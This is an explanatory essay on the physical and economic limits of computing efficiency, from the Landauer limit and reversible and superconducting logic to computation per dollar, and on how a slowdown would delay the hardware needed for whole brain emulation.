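The capacitance of on-chip wire has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre for 15 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about 240 nm of wire for each transistor that switches. At 0.7 volts, charging that much wire takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Shorter wires would reduce this energy, but a lower voltage would reduce it more, since charging the same wire at 0.1 volts would take a forty-ninth of the energy.

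Ho and colleagues combined these ranges by drawing thousands of random values from them. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. At that efficiency, each operation would still use about 74,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit.

If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, as the paper assumes, the H100's efficiency could improve 207-fold and the GB300's about 160-fold. But a GB300 does only six times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and comparing its 4-bit efficiency directly with the limit leaves room for about a 440-fold improvement. At the rate of Koomey's law, a 160- to 440-fold gain would take 20 to 24 years, so chips would reach the limit in the second half of the 2040s.

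The lowest voltages in the model may be out of reach. Ho and colleagues allow for 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They think complex logic would be extremely hard to run at the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, where an "on" transistor would carry only about four times as much current as an "off" one.

### A ceiling on computation per dollar

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, includes a cap on computation per dollar that follows from this estimate. It assumes that electricity will fall from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules:

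5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule × 3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations per dollar

Epoch AI rounds this down to 10²⁴ and spreads it over ten years of use, which gives 10²³ operations per year per dollar. This cap assumes that the whole dollar goes on electricity and the hardware costs almost nothing. The starting point is an H100, which can do about 3 × 10²² operations a year and costs $30,000 to $40,000. That is roughly 10¹⁸ operations per year per dollar, a hundred-thousandth of the cap.

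Part of the gap arises because the cap is in 4-bit operations and the starting figure is in 16-bit ones. If both are in 16-bit operations, the cap falls to about 10²². If electricity also stays at 10 cents, the cap falls to 10²¹, the bottom of the range that Epoch AI considers plausible, which extends up to 10²⁵.

| Cap on operations per year per dollar | Room for growth from 10¹⁸ | Years at a doubling every 1.7 years | Years at a doubling every 3 years |
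| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ (16-bit, electricity at 10 cents) | 1,000 times | 17 | 30 |
| 10²² (16-bit, electricity at 1 cent) | 10,000 times | 23 | 40 |
| 10²³ (default in *GATE*) | 100,000 times | 28 | 50 |
| 10²⁵ (top of the range in *GATE*) | 10 million times | 40 | 70 |

The model starts in 2025, so the earliest date in the table is about 2042. The 10²¹ row is most relevant to a buyer who needs 16-bit numbers and doesn't expect electricity to become ten times cheaper.

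Growth in computation per dollar would probably slow well before the cap. In *GATE*, the growth rate is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the cap. Under the default cap of five orders of magnitude, if computation per dollar initially doubled every 1.7 years and nothing else affected its growth, the first two and a half orders of magnitude would take about 20 years, compared with 14 at a constant rate. The first four and a half would take 65 years.

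### Does density or energy run out first?

People who follow chip design disagree about how much of this room engineers can use. Those who think they can use plenty of it usually argue from size. The industry's roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, some 20 times the density of Nvidia's chips in 2020. Manufacturers could then stack logic as they already stack flash memory. A chip 30 mm on each side with 100 layers would hold about 90 trillion transistors, and there would still be some two billion silicon atoms per transistor. On this view, physics is far from stopping progress, which is limited instead by manufacturing cost and engineers' ingenuity.

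Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the physics of computing, estimates that a transistor switch on the H100's manufacturing process takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules and that a fast switch can never take less than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Density could still rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but unless energy per switch fell to match, most of the extra transistors would have to sit idle or run slowly. He adds that moving data takes far more energy than switching. Fetching one bit from memory one centimetre away uses about 10⁻¹² joules, as much as one or two complete 16-bit operations on an H100.

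The two sides disagree less about transistors than it seems. The optimists' argument hardly depends on energy per switch, which some of them expect to improve even more slowly than Cannell does. They argue that today's chips run at speeds where a lot of extra power adds little performance, so a designer with more transistors could run them all more slowly and get more work from each joule.

Heat makes this less attractive for stacked chips. An H100 gives off up to 86 watts per square centimetre, so 100 layers would give off 8,600 watts per square centimetre. The best silicon cooling mentioned earlier removed 790. Unless coolant could flow between the layers, or running slowly saved a lot of energy per operation, the stack would have to run at about a tenth of full speed. It would then use 100 times as much silicon as a single layer at full speed to do about nine times the work. Stacking would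 raise computation per dollar only if each added layer cost less than about a tenth of a normal chip.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether hardware or energy is the scarcer resource, and current costs suggest that, for now, it is hardware. A GB300 and its electricity cost about $48,100 over five years, of which $6,100 is electricity. If the hardware became free, a dollar would buy about eight times as much computation, even with no improvement in efficiency. The optimists can therefore be right for the next three doublings, which would take five years at the recent rate and nine at the slower one. After that, growth has to come from more operations per joule or cheaper electricity, and Cannell's limit matters much more.

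His figure for the smallest practical switch is at least twice as high as anything in the range that Ho and colleagues use. If he is right, their 207-fold gain is too optimistic. A rough check of the wires supports him. Suppose the voltage never goes below 0.5 volts and wires shorten only from 240 to 190 nm, as Ho and colleagues infer from the industry's roadmap. The energy to charge a wire then falls by a factor of only 2.5, the same as Cannell's factor for a switch. Ho and colleagues also estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs. Removing all of that overhead would bring the total gain in efficiency to 25-fold. If hardware were also free, computation per dollar could rise about 200-fold, which would take 13 years if it doubled every 1.7 years and 23 years if it doubled every three.

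Cannell's short-term forecast has done well so far. In late 2021 he gave a 65% chance that operations per joule would rise tenfold by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would rise a hundredfold. He expected about a factor of two from better manufacturing and about five from circuits for short numbers. Nvidia's GB300 does 1.4 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the 250-watt version of its A100, and six times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Together these make an 8.6-fold gain, with three years left in the forecast. He also expected computation per dollar to keep growing after Moore's law ended, because better circuit designs would still bring some improvement.

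### Reversible logic

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, and the limit of Ho and colleagues applies only to chips that turn nearly all their switching energy into heat. A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo each step, so it doesn't need to erase anything. If its voltages also rise and fall gradually, a technique called adiabatic computing, most of the energy can flow back to the power supply for reuse. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes reversible computing as necessary for progress once ordinary efficiency gains slow down.

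In August 2025 the London company Vaire tested Ice River, a chip that combines reversible logic with a power supply that recovers energy. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit, which fits the 30% saving (1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71). It also gives a clock speed of 500 MHz, about a quarter of the H100's.

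The chip is far from a competitive processor. According to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, Vaire made it on a 22 nm process and limited its logic to adders and circuits that pass bits along a chain. The company was designing a second chip to compete on speed, power and area. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

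Saving much more than 30% would probably mean running more slowly. Hannah Earley, a cofounder of Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the power to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip using half the electricity.

Running chips more slowly to save energy would not pay at today's prices. Replacing one GB300 with two half-speed chips at the same price each would save about $3,000 of electricity over five years but add $42,000 in hardware costs. Running at half speed pays only if the original chip's electricity costs more than twice as much as the chip. Reversible logic could therefore raise the limit on computation per dollar, but it would do little for buyers until hardware was much cheaper. Even a 30% energy saving with no loss of speed would cut the lifetime cost of a GB300 by only about 4%.

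### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, but most must operate at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Johnson (2026) compares one type, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, with ordinary 5 nm logic. A 4-bit multiplication takes 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules in the superconducting circuit and 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 100,000 times as much, in the ordinary one. Including the energy used for cooling reduces the superconducting circuit's advantage to about 100 times.

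Including cooling, the superconducting multiplication uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, while the estimated limit for ordinary silicon is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per 4-bit operation. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is for a single circuit and the second is uncertain by a factor of five, but it suggests that superconducting logic of this kind would not be much more efficient than the best possible silicon. It might reach that efficiency sooner, however. Its advantage is larger for moving data, about 1,000 times after cooling, and ordinary chips lose much of their energy that way.

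Cooling circuits does not get around the Landauer limit either. Erasing bits at 4 kelvins takes less energy, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved, and real ones use over ten times as much as a perfect one.

Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a bit stored as the position of one vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. Amir (2026) reports in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that flipping the bit can take about five times the Landauer limit at −269 °C. That is about 2 × 10⁻²² joules. If cooling multiplies this energy by 1,000, as Johnson's figures imply, each flip uses about 70 times the room-temperature limit.

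Memory is also the main obstacle to building a whole superconducting computer. Stockholm University's *Word and bit line operation of a 1x1 μm2 superconducting vortex-based memory* puts the best conventional superconducting memory at about 100 square micrometres per bit. That is nearly 5,000 times the size of an SRAM cell on TSMC's 5 nm process, which takes up 0.021 square micrometres. The Stockholm group's vortex memory cell, at one square micrometre, is still almost 50 times as large as the SRAM cell. *A tiny superconducting sandwich could help computers use less energy* (Mullen, November 2026) describes another candidate, developed at MIT, which combines superconducting and magnetic layers so that it keeps its data without power. It was a single device, and manufacturers would have to make billions of them cheaply before superconducting computers could compete on price.

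## How long would a slowdown delay the hardware for brain simulation?

A slowdown would delay the hardware for a detailed brain simulation much more than for a simple one, because the detailed simulation was further away to begin with. A 2008 roadmap estimated that $1 million would buy enough computation for a simple simulation of a human brain in 2042 and for a detailed one in 2068. If growth in computation per dollar had slowed in 2025 to tenfold per decade, those dates would have moved to about 2053 and 2093.

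AI chips did not show this slowdown. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought about 60 times as much 16-bit computation as the roadmap's trend implied.

### The rule for delays

Suppose the hardware for a simulation is *n* years away while computation per dollar doubles every *d*₁ years. Computation per dollar then has to double *n* ÷ *d*₁ times. If each doubling takes *d*₂ years instead,

new waiting time = *n* × *d*₂ ÷ *d*₁

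If the doubling time lengthens from two years to three, hardware that was 6 years away arrives in 9, a delay of 3 years, and hardware that was 40 years away arrives in 60, a delay of 20 years. The formula also works with the time computation per dollar takes to grow tenfold, because only the ratio of the new time to the old matters.

A slowdown lengthens only the growth that remains when it begins. If the doubling time lengthened after 20 of the 40 years, the remaining 20 years would stretch to 30, a delay of 10 years. The rule also assumes that growth continues at the new rate. If computation per dollar stops growing before the hardware becomes affordable on that budget, it never will.

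### What the roadmap required

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and computing experts. For each level of detail, they estimated the computing power needed by multiplying the number of parts to simulate, the operations each part needs per update, and the updates per second.

A spiking neural network treats each neuron as a simple unit that sends out a pulse when its inputs are strong enough. An electrophysiological simulation divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and calculates the electrical state of every compartment 10,000 times a second. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so the roadmap covers levels from groups of neurons down to single molecules:

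| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Year $1 million is enough, commodity trend | Year $1 million is enough, supercomputer trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemicals inside each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The roadmap's figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second for the spiking network may be ten times too low. The roadmap lists 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. Using the higher figure would move the commodity date from 2042 to 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable" and accurate only to an order of magnitude. The calculations below use 10¹⁸.

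The commodity trend comes from the prices of ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the instructions per second a dollar buys rose tenfold every 5.6 years. They assumed that floating-point speed grows slightly more slowly, which gives

millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (year − 2007) ÷ 5.6)

in 2007 dollars, or a tenfold rise every 6.4 years. For $1 million to buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, each dollar has to buy a million million FLOP/s, and the formula reaches that level in late 2042.

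Even without a slowdown, the date is very uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom give a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the 5.6-year figure. The hardware to simulate a spiking network would arrive in 2029 at 3.5 years and in 2063 at 8.7 years. The hardware to simulate electrophysiology would arrive in 2045 and 2102, respectively.

### The roadmap's supercomputer dates

The supercomputer dates in the table look much too early. They seem to be based on a price of $1 million for Roadrunner, the US machine that reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. From there, three tenfold increases at 3.7 years each lead to 2019, and seven lead to late 2033. But the same roadmap puts Roadrunner's price at about $100 million. Making up the hundredfold difference takes two more tenfold increases, or 7.4 years, which moves the dates to 2026 and 2041. The formula in the roadmap's appendix, which uses the $100 million price, gives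 the same result.

The tenfold time of 3.7 years is also doubtful. It comes from a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which does not include prices. The machines on the list got faster partly because their owners bought more processors, which raises speed without raising computation per dollar.

A later supercomputer, El Capitan in the US, provides a rough check. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives its speed as 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the typical cost of a supercomputer of this kind as $600 million. At that cost, adjusted for inflation, El Capitan provides about 400 times as much computation per dollar as Roadrunner did roughly 16 and a half years earlier, which is a tenfold increase every 6.3 years.

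That rate almost exactly matches the commodity trend. If it held from Roadrunner's real price onward, $1 million would buy enough hardware for a spiking network in about 2039 and for electrophysiology in about 2065. Two machines with rounded prices are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that the commodity dates are the better guide.

### If growth had slowed in 2025

The tenfold times of 10 and 16 years that AI Impacts reported in 2017 can serve as examples of a serious slowdown. Before rounding, the commodity date for a spiking network is 2042.8, which is 17.8 years after the start of 2025. If the tenfold time had risen from 6.36 years to 10 at that point, the wait would have become 17.8 × 10 ÷ 6.36 = 28 years. The same calculation gives the other dates:

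| Simulation for $1 million | No slowdown | Tenfold every 10 years from 2025 | Tenfold every 16 years from 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking neural network | 2042 | 2053 | 2070 |
| Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2093 | 2134 |

The slowdown would delay the spiking network simulation by 10 or 27 years and the electrophysiological simulation by 25 or 66 years, depending on the rate. At the slower of the two rates, someone born in 2025 could expect to live to see an affordable spiking network simulation but not an affordable electrophysiological one.

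A slowdown would also lengthen the gap between simulating animals and simulating people. A mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses, the connections between neurons, as a human brain. If the computation needed is proportional to the number of synapses, computation per dollar must grow about a thousandfold after mouse simulations become affordable before human ones do. That would take 19 years on the commodity trend, but 30 or 48 years at the slower rates in the table. People would have much longer to watch animal simulations improve before a human one became affordable.

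*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025) extrapolated trends in supercomputers and brain measurement methods to estimate dates of about 2034 for a cell-by-cell simulation of a mouse brain, about 2044 for a marmoset brain, and probably later than 2044 for a human brain. A slowdown in computation per dollar would affect these dates less if governments kept building larger supercomputers, because the dates do not assume a fixed budget.

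### What $1 million bought at the end of 2025

The roadmap uses 2007 dollars, and $1 million then was worth about $1.56 million in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 88 billion 16-bit operations per second, so $1.56 million bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

The 32-bit figure is less certain. Halving the 16-bit speed gives 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, but this is an upper bound because AI chips reach their highest speeds only with shorter numbers. An H100's ordinary 32-bit circuits do about 67 trillion operations per second. At $26,000 per chip, $1.56 million would buy 60 H100s, which together would do only about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

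| | FLOP/s for $1 million in 2007 dollars, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Roadmap's commodity trend | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| AI chips, 32-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ to 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| AI chips, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Roadmap's supercomputer formula, Roadrunner at $100 million | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Roadmap's supercomputer dates, Roadrunner at $1 million | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ |

At 16 bits, AI chips were about 60 times ahead of the commodity trend, equivalent to 11 years of progress. At 32 bits, they were 2 to 30 times ahead. They were still far behind both versions of the supercomputer trend.

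Much of the lead over the commodity trend comes from switching to a kind of hardware that the trend left out, so the lead does not show that progress sped up after 2008. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mention debates about whether consumer graphics chips should count as costing around $0.20 per billion FLOP/s, a price already more than 1,000 times better than the commodity trend. They note that brain emulation would become several orders of magnitude cheaper if it could run on such chips.

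The lead still brings the dates forward. At 16 bits, computation per dollar has to rise only about sevenfold more for a spiking network. The table below starts from the end of 2025 and uses the recent tenfold time of 5.8 years, followed by the two slower rates:

| Simulation for $1 million, 16-bit | Tenfold every 5.8 years | Tenfold every 10 years | Tenfold every 16 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
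| Spiking neural network | 2031 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Electrophysiology | 2054 | 2075 | 2104 |

Even with the slowest growth, the hardware to simulate a spiking network would be available before the roadmap's date of 2042. But a slowdown would delay the hardware for an electrophysiological simulation by 20 to 50 years.

These dates depend on 16-bit arithmetic being accurate enough. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit operations when they estimate the speed needed to simulate neurons, but they assume the neurons' states are stored as 32-bit numbers. If the arithmetic also needed 32 bits and computation per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, the hardware for a spiking network would arrive between 2036 and 2046.

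Epoch AI's prices also cover only the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for Colossus, a machine with 200,000 Nvidia chips owned by the AI company xAI, cost $7 billion. That is $35,000 per chip, about a quarter more than an H100 cost in 2024. Raising the price by a quarter delays every date in the table by 6 to 18 months.

The roadmap's memory forecast was much too optimistic. The roadmap estimated that a spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes and an electrophysiological simulation 10,000, and predicted that $1 million would buy either amount in 2019. El Capitan has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. Its price also covers processors, and slower memory is cheaper, but $1 million still buys far less fast memory than either simulation needs.

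### Random scenarios instead of a single date

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) replaced the roadmap's single dates with 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario has a randomly chosen level of detail (usually near electrophysiology), a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the growth of computation per dollar. The hardware is ready in the first year that the budget buys enough computation. The emulation also requires advances in brain scanning and neuroscience, which have their own random dates.

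In the main version, computation per dollar follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Sandberg fitted each curve to a random sample of historical data compiled by Koh and Magee. He also tried Nordhaus's data and an exponential curve without a ceiling.

| Growth curve | Scenarios that never reach the hardware | Median arrival of the emulation, if it arrives | Middle half of arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
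| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
| Exponential | 0% | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

The medians leave out the scenarios that fail. In the main version, 20% of scenarios fail, and counting them as "never" moves the median from 2064 to the early 2070s. With Nordhaus's data, most scenarios fail, so there is no date by which half succeed, even though the successful ones arrive earlier on average. The 2064 date is not a forecast for hardware alone, because hardware was the last thing to arrive in only 56% of scenarios in the main version.

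Removing the ceiling delays the median by 51 years because a single exponential, which has to fit the whole historical record, follows the slow long-term average. An S-curve can match the faster growth after about 2000 and continue it for decades before levelling off. Most S-curves therefore reach the requirement before the ceiling slows them much.

Many of the ceilings are implausibly high. In the median S-curve, a dollar in 2100 buys 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS, or about 8 × 10²⁶ instructions per second. That is more than 200 billion times the default cap in Epoch AI's *GATE*, which is about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per dollar. At the top of Sandberg's 90% range, one dollar would buy more speed than Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer. If limits like those in *GATE* hold, far more than 20% of the scenarios would fail. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate.

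The exponential's date is closest to what neuroscientists expect. In *What are memories made of?*, a 2025 survey, the median neuroscientist expected the first human brain emulation in about 2125. But respondents were estimating when the whole problem would be solved, including the science, so the similar dates don't show that they expect slow progress in hardware.

### Matching a brain instead of simulating one

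A computer might do what a brain does without simulating its neurons, and most estimates of the hardware needed for this are much lower than those for simulation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) started from the retina, which processes about ten images of a million points each second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each point, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

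Moravec checked the estimate for a whole brain against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain applied its computing power to chess with an efficiency of about one-thirtieth.

Moravec expected a machine of this speed to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Some engineers were predicting that chips would soon stop improving, partly because of tunnelling. He replied that engineers had overcome a similar list of problems in the 1970s and that switches based on quantum interference could eventually replace ordinary transistors.

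Moravec was right about the date, at least for 16-bit arithmetic. 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s by the conversion in Grace (2015). After inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025, which bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the average price for AI chips. This is a share of a larger machine, since nobody sells a datacentre chip for $2,000. The replacement for transistors never came and was not needed. By 2009 Moravec had concluded that computers were no longer getting cheaper so quickly and that closing the gap would take another 20 to 30 years, but his original forecast has been more accurate.

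AI Impacts estimated in 2017 when hardware would perform as many computations as a human brain for what it costs to employ a person. It estimated the brain's computation at 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A worker paid $100 an hour around the clock for three years would cost about $2.6 million, so the hardware would have to provide 4 to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that this had already happened, a 45% chance that it would happen by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would happen later.

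In the most demanding case, computation per dollar had to rise about 430-fold. That would take 10.5 years if it rose tenfold every four years, but 41 years if it rose tenfold every 16 years. At 16-bit precision, the average AI chip at the end of 2025 was already near the top of the required range, so a later slowdown could hardly delay this milestone.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses an even lower figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's preferred estimate of the computation needed to match a brain's abilities in a brain-like way. At the end of 2025, AI chips with that speed cost about $11,000. Reproducing one particular person's brain in a spiking network would take 1,000 times as much computation, by the roadmap's estimate.

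Grace also calculated the cost of renting hardware for the roadmap's simulations. In 2015, it would have been about $100,000 an hour for a spiking network, about $1 billion for a simulation of the neurons' electrophysiology, and about $1 trillion for one that included their chemistry. If computation per dollar rose tenfold every four years, these costs would match the wage of a worker paid $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055, respectively.

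Prices have fallen more slowly than that. In March 2026, renting enough H100s for 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second cost about $2,400 an hour, compared with the roughly $160 that Grace's rate implies. The chip shortage had raised rents, but even at October 2025 prices the H100s would have cost about $1,700 an hour.

### The electricity for a detailed simulation

Cheaper hardware would eventually stop making a large simulation affordable, because the electricity would cost too much. At the GB300's efficiency, a spiking network would use about 560 kilowatts, which costs about $490,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the electricity would cost roughly $130,000 a year by 2031, which a project that can spend $1 million on hardware could afford.

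An electrophysiological simulation would use 10,000 times as much power, or about 5.6 gigawatts. Even if chips became 160 times as efficient as the GB300, the limit implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate, the simulation would still use about 35 megawatts, and its electricity would cost $30 million a year. So in 2068, the roadmap's date, $1 million might buy the machine, but two weeks of electricity would cost more than that.

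The caps in *GATE*, which include the cost of electricity, lead to the same problem. Under the default cap, 10²² FLOP/s would never cost less than about $3 million, so a $1 million project could not buy it however fast computation per dollar grew. If the simulation needs 16-bit numbers and electricity stays at 10 cents, the minimum rises to about $300 million.

Eliasmith (2015), in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, assumed that the number of neurons a computer can simulate doubles every 18 months, and expected artificial agents with roughly human abilities within 50 years. But he thought conventional computers would use too much power to make simulations on that scale affordable, so he expected most artificial agents to run on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and use far less energy. Analog versions save the most energy but are noisier and less reliable.

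Many of these chips save energy by computing only in response to events. A conventional simulation updates every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a pulse arrives. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a pulse reaches it, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate reduces the computation about a hundredfold. If that reduction applied in full to the roadmap's spiking network, the network would need only 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and $1 million would have bought more than that at the end of 2025. At the recent rate, computation per dollar takes 12 years to grow a hundredfold.

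The saving is smaller when many neurons fire at once, because keeping track of the events also takes computation. Detailed models of neurons are also harder to run this way, since their electrical state changes continuously. Neuromorphic machines are still small. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, so the roadmap's 10¹⁵ connections would take about 7,800 such machines.

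### Larger budgets and slower simulations

A project with more money does not have to wait for prices to fall as far:

years saved = tenfold time × log₁₀(new budget ÷ old budget)

A project that spends $1 billion instead of $1 million can buy the hardware for brain simulation sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for computation per dollar to grow 1,000-fold. That growth takes 19 years on the roadmap's commodity trend and 11 years on its supercomputer trend. After a slowdown, it would take 30 years if computation per dollar grows tenfold every 10 years, and 48 years if it grows tenfold every 16 years.

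A larger budget can therefore cancel a slowdown. The table shows how much a project would have to spend, in 2007 dollars, to keep the roadmap's commodity dates if growth had slowed in 2025:

| Simulation and original date | Tenfold every 10 years | Tenfold every 16 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking neural network, 2042 | $10 million | $50 million |
| Electrophysiology, 2068 | $300 million | $13 billion |

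Only the last of these would be extraordinary for a scientific project, and AI companies already spend that much on a single machine. Colossus does about 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, enough at peak speed to run 200 spiking networks, at about $35 million each. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a human-scale model that ran on 14,000 graphics chips, and *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator on the scale of 100 trillion synapses, a tenth of the number in the roadmap.

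The largest machines have recently grown more because of bigger budgets than because of cheaper computation. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold. Computation per dollar therefore rose only about 1.3-fold a year. If these trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would do 2 × 10²² operations per second, twice the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. It would cost $200 billion and use 9 gigawatts. But budgets can't keep growing at this rate for long, since the leading machine would cost about $5 trillion by 2035.

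Even the owner of a large enough machine might not use it to simulate a brain. Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so he set the threshold at $1,000. Grace considered this far too strict, because a machine that could replace a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million over three years. Raising the acceptable price from $1,000 to $1 million makes the date earlier by three tenfold times, as much as the slowdowns in the tables above would delay many of the milestones. Researchers who want to study one brain might pay far more than either amount for what they could learn from the simulation.

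They could also accept a simulation that runs slower than a real brain. Sandberg's model assumes real time, but he notes that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power. Running at a thousandth of normal speed would shorten the wait by as many years as a budget 1,000 times larger. One simulated day would then take 2.7 years. That might be fast enough to test how a brain responds to a few seconds of sound, but not to hold a conversation with it. The machine would still need enough memory for the whole brain.

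## Is computing power what holds brain simulation back?

Computing power isn't the main obstacle to brain simulation today. Supercomputers have already run simplified models with as many neurons as a human brain, but neuroscientists lack the wiring maps and recordings needed to make such a model behave like a real brain. Hardware could become the main obstacle later if a faithful simulation needs a lot of detail or if programs keep using only a small fraction of a machine's speed.

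A slowdown in computation per dollar delays brain emulation only if hardware is the last requirement to arrive. If the hardware became affordable in 2035 but the neuroscience took until 2055, delaying the hardware by 15 years would make no difference, and delaying it by 30 years would delay emulation by 10.

### Which requirement arrives last?

In Sandberg's 2014 model, a brain emulation needs affordable hardware, a detailed enough scan, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The first three numeric columns show how often each requirement was the last to be met in the scenarios that succeeded.

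| Price data | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last | Scenarios that fail because hardware never suffices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koh and Magee | 56% | 35% | 8% | 20% |
| Nordhaus | 32% | 51% | 17% | 51% |

If failed scenarios count as cases where hardware was the obstacle, hardware is the obstacle in about two thirds of scenarios with either dataset. Its share is 20% + 80% × 56% = 65% with Koh and Magee's data and 51% + 49% × 32% = 67% with Nordhaus's. When failures are left out, the main obstacle seems to switch from hardware with Koh and Magee's data to neuroscience with Nordhaus's. This is because computation per dollar levels off at a lower ceiling with Nordhaus's data, so many of the scenarios that need the most computation fail and drop out of the shares.

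That result depends heavily on guesses about the other two requirements, scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and take about ten more, and he allowed a much wider range of times for the neuroscience. He calls the model little more than a combination of his own guesses. If the neuroscience is harder than he assumed, hardware is less likely to be the last requirement met.

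Whether hardware or neuroscience is ready last also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for cheaper machines. If neuroscience is last, human emulation could come suddenly after decades without visible progress, and computers might by then be cheap enough to run many emulations at once.

### The largest simulations so far

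The table shows three human-scale simulations and a much more detailed one of a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of its brain. The figures for the first two come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Level of detail | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | spiking network | 578 times slower than real time |
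| Digital Twin Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | spiking network | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | hundreds of compartments per neuron | up to 32 times slower |
| *CerebroSim* (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | spiking network | – |

The Digital Twin Brain has the right number of neurons but not the right connections. Its makers inferred the wiring from brain scans that cannot show single cells. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, it has about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain, and it simulated about five minutes of brain activity. *CerebroSim* has twice as many synapses, but its wiring also comes from such scans.

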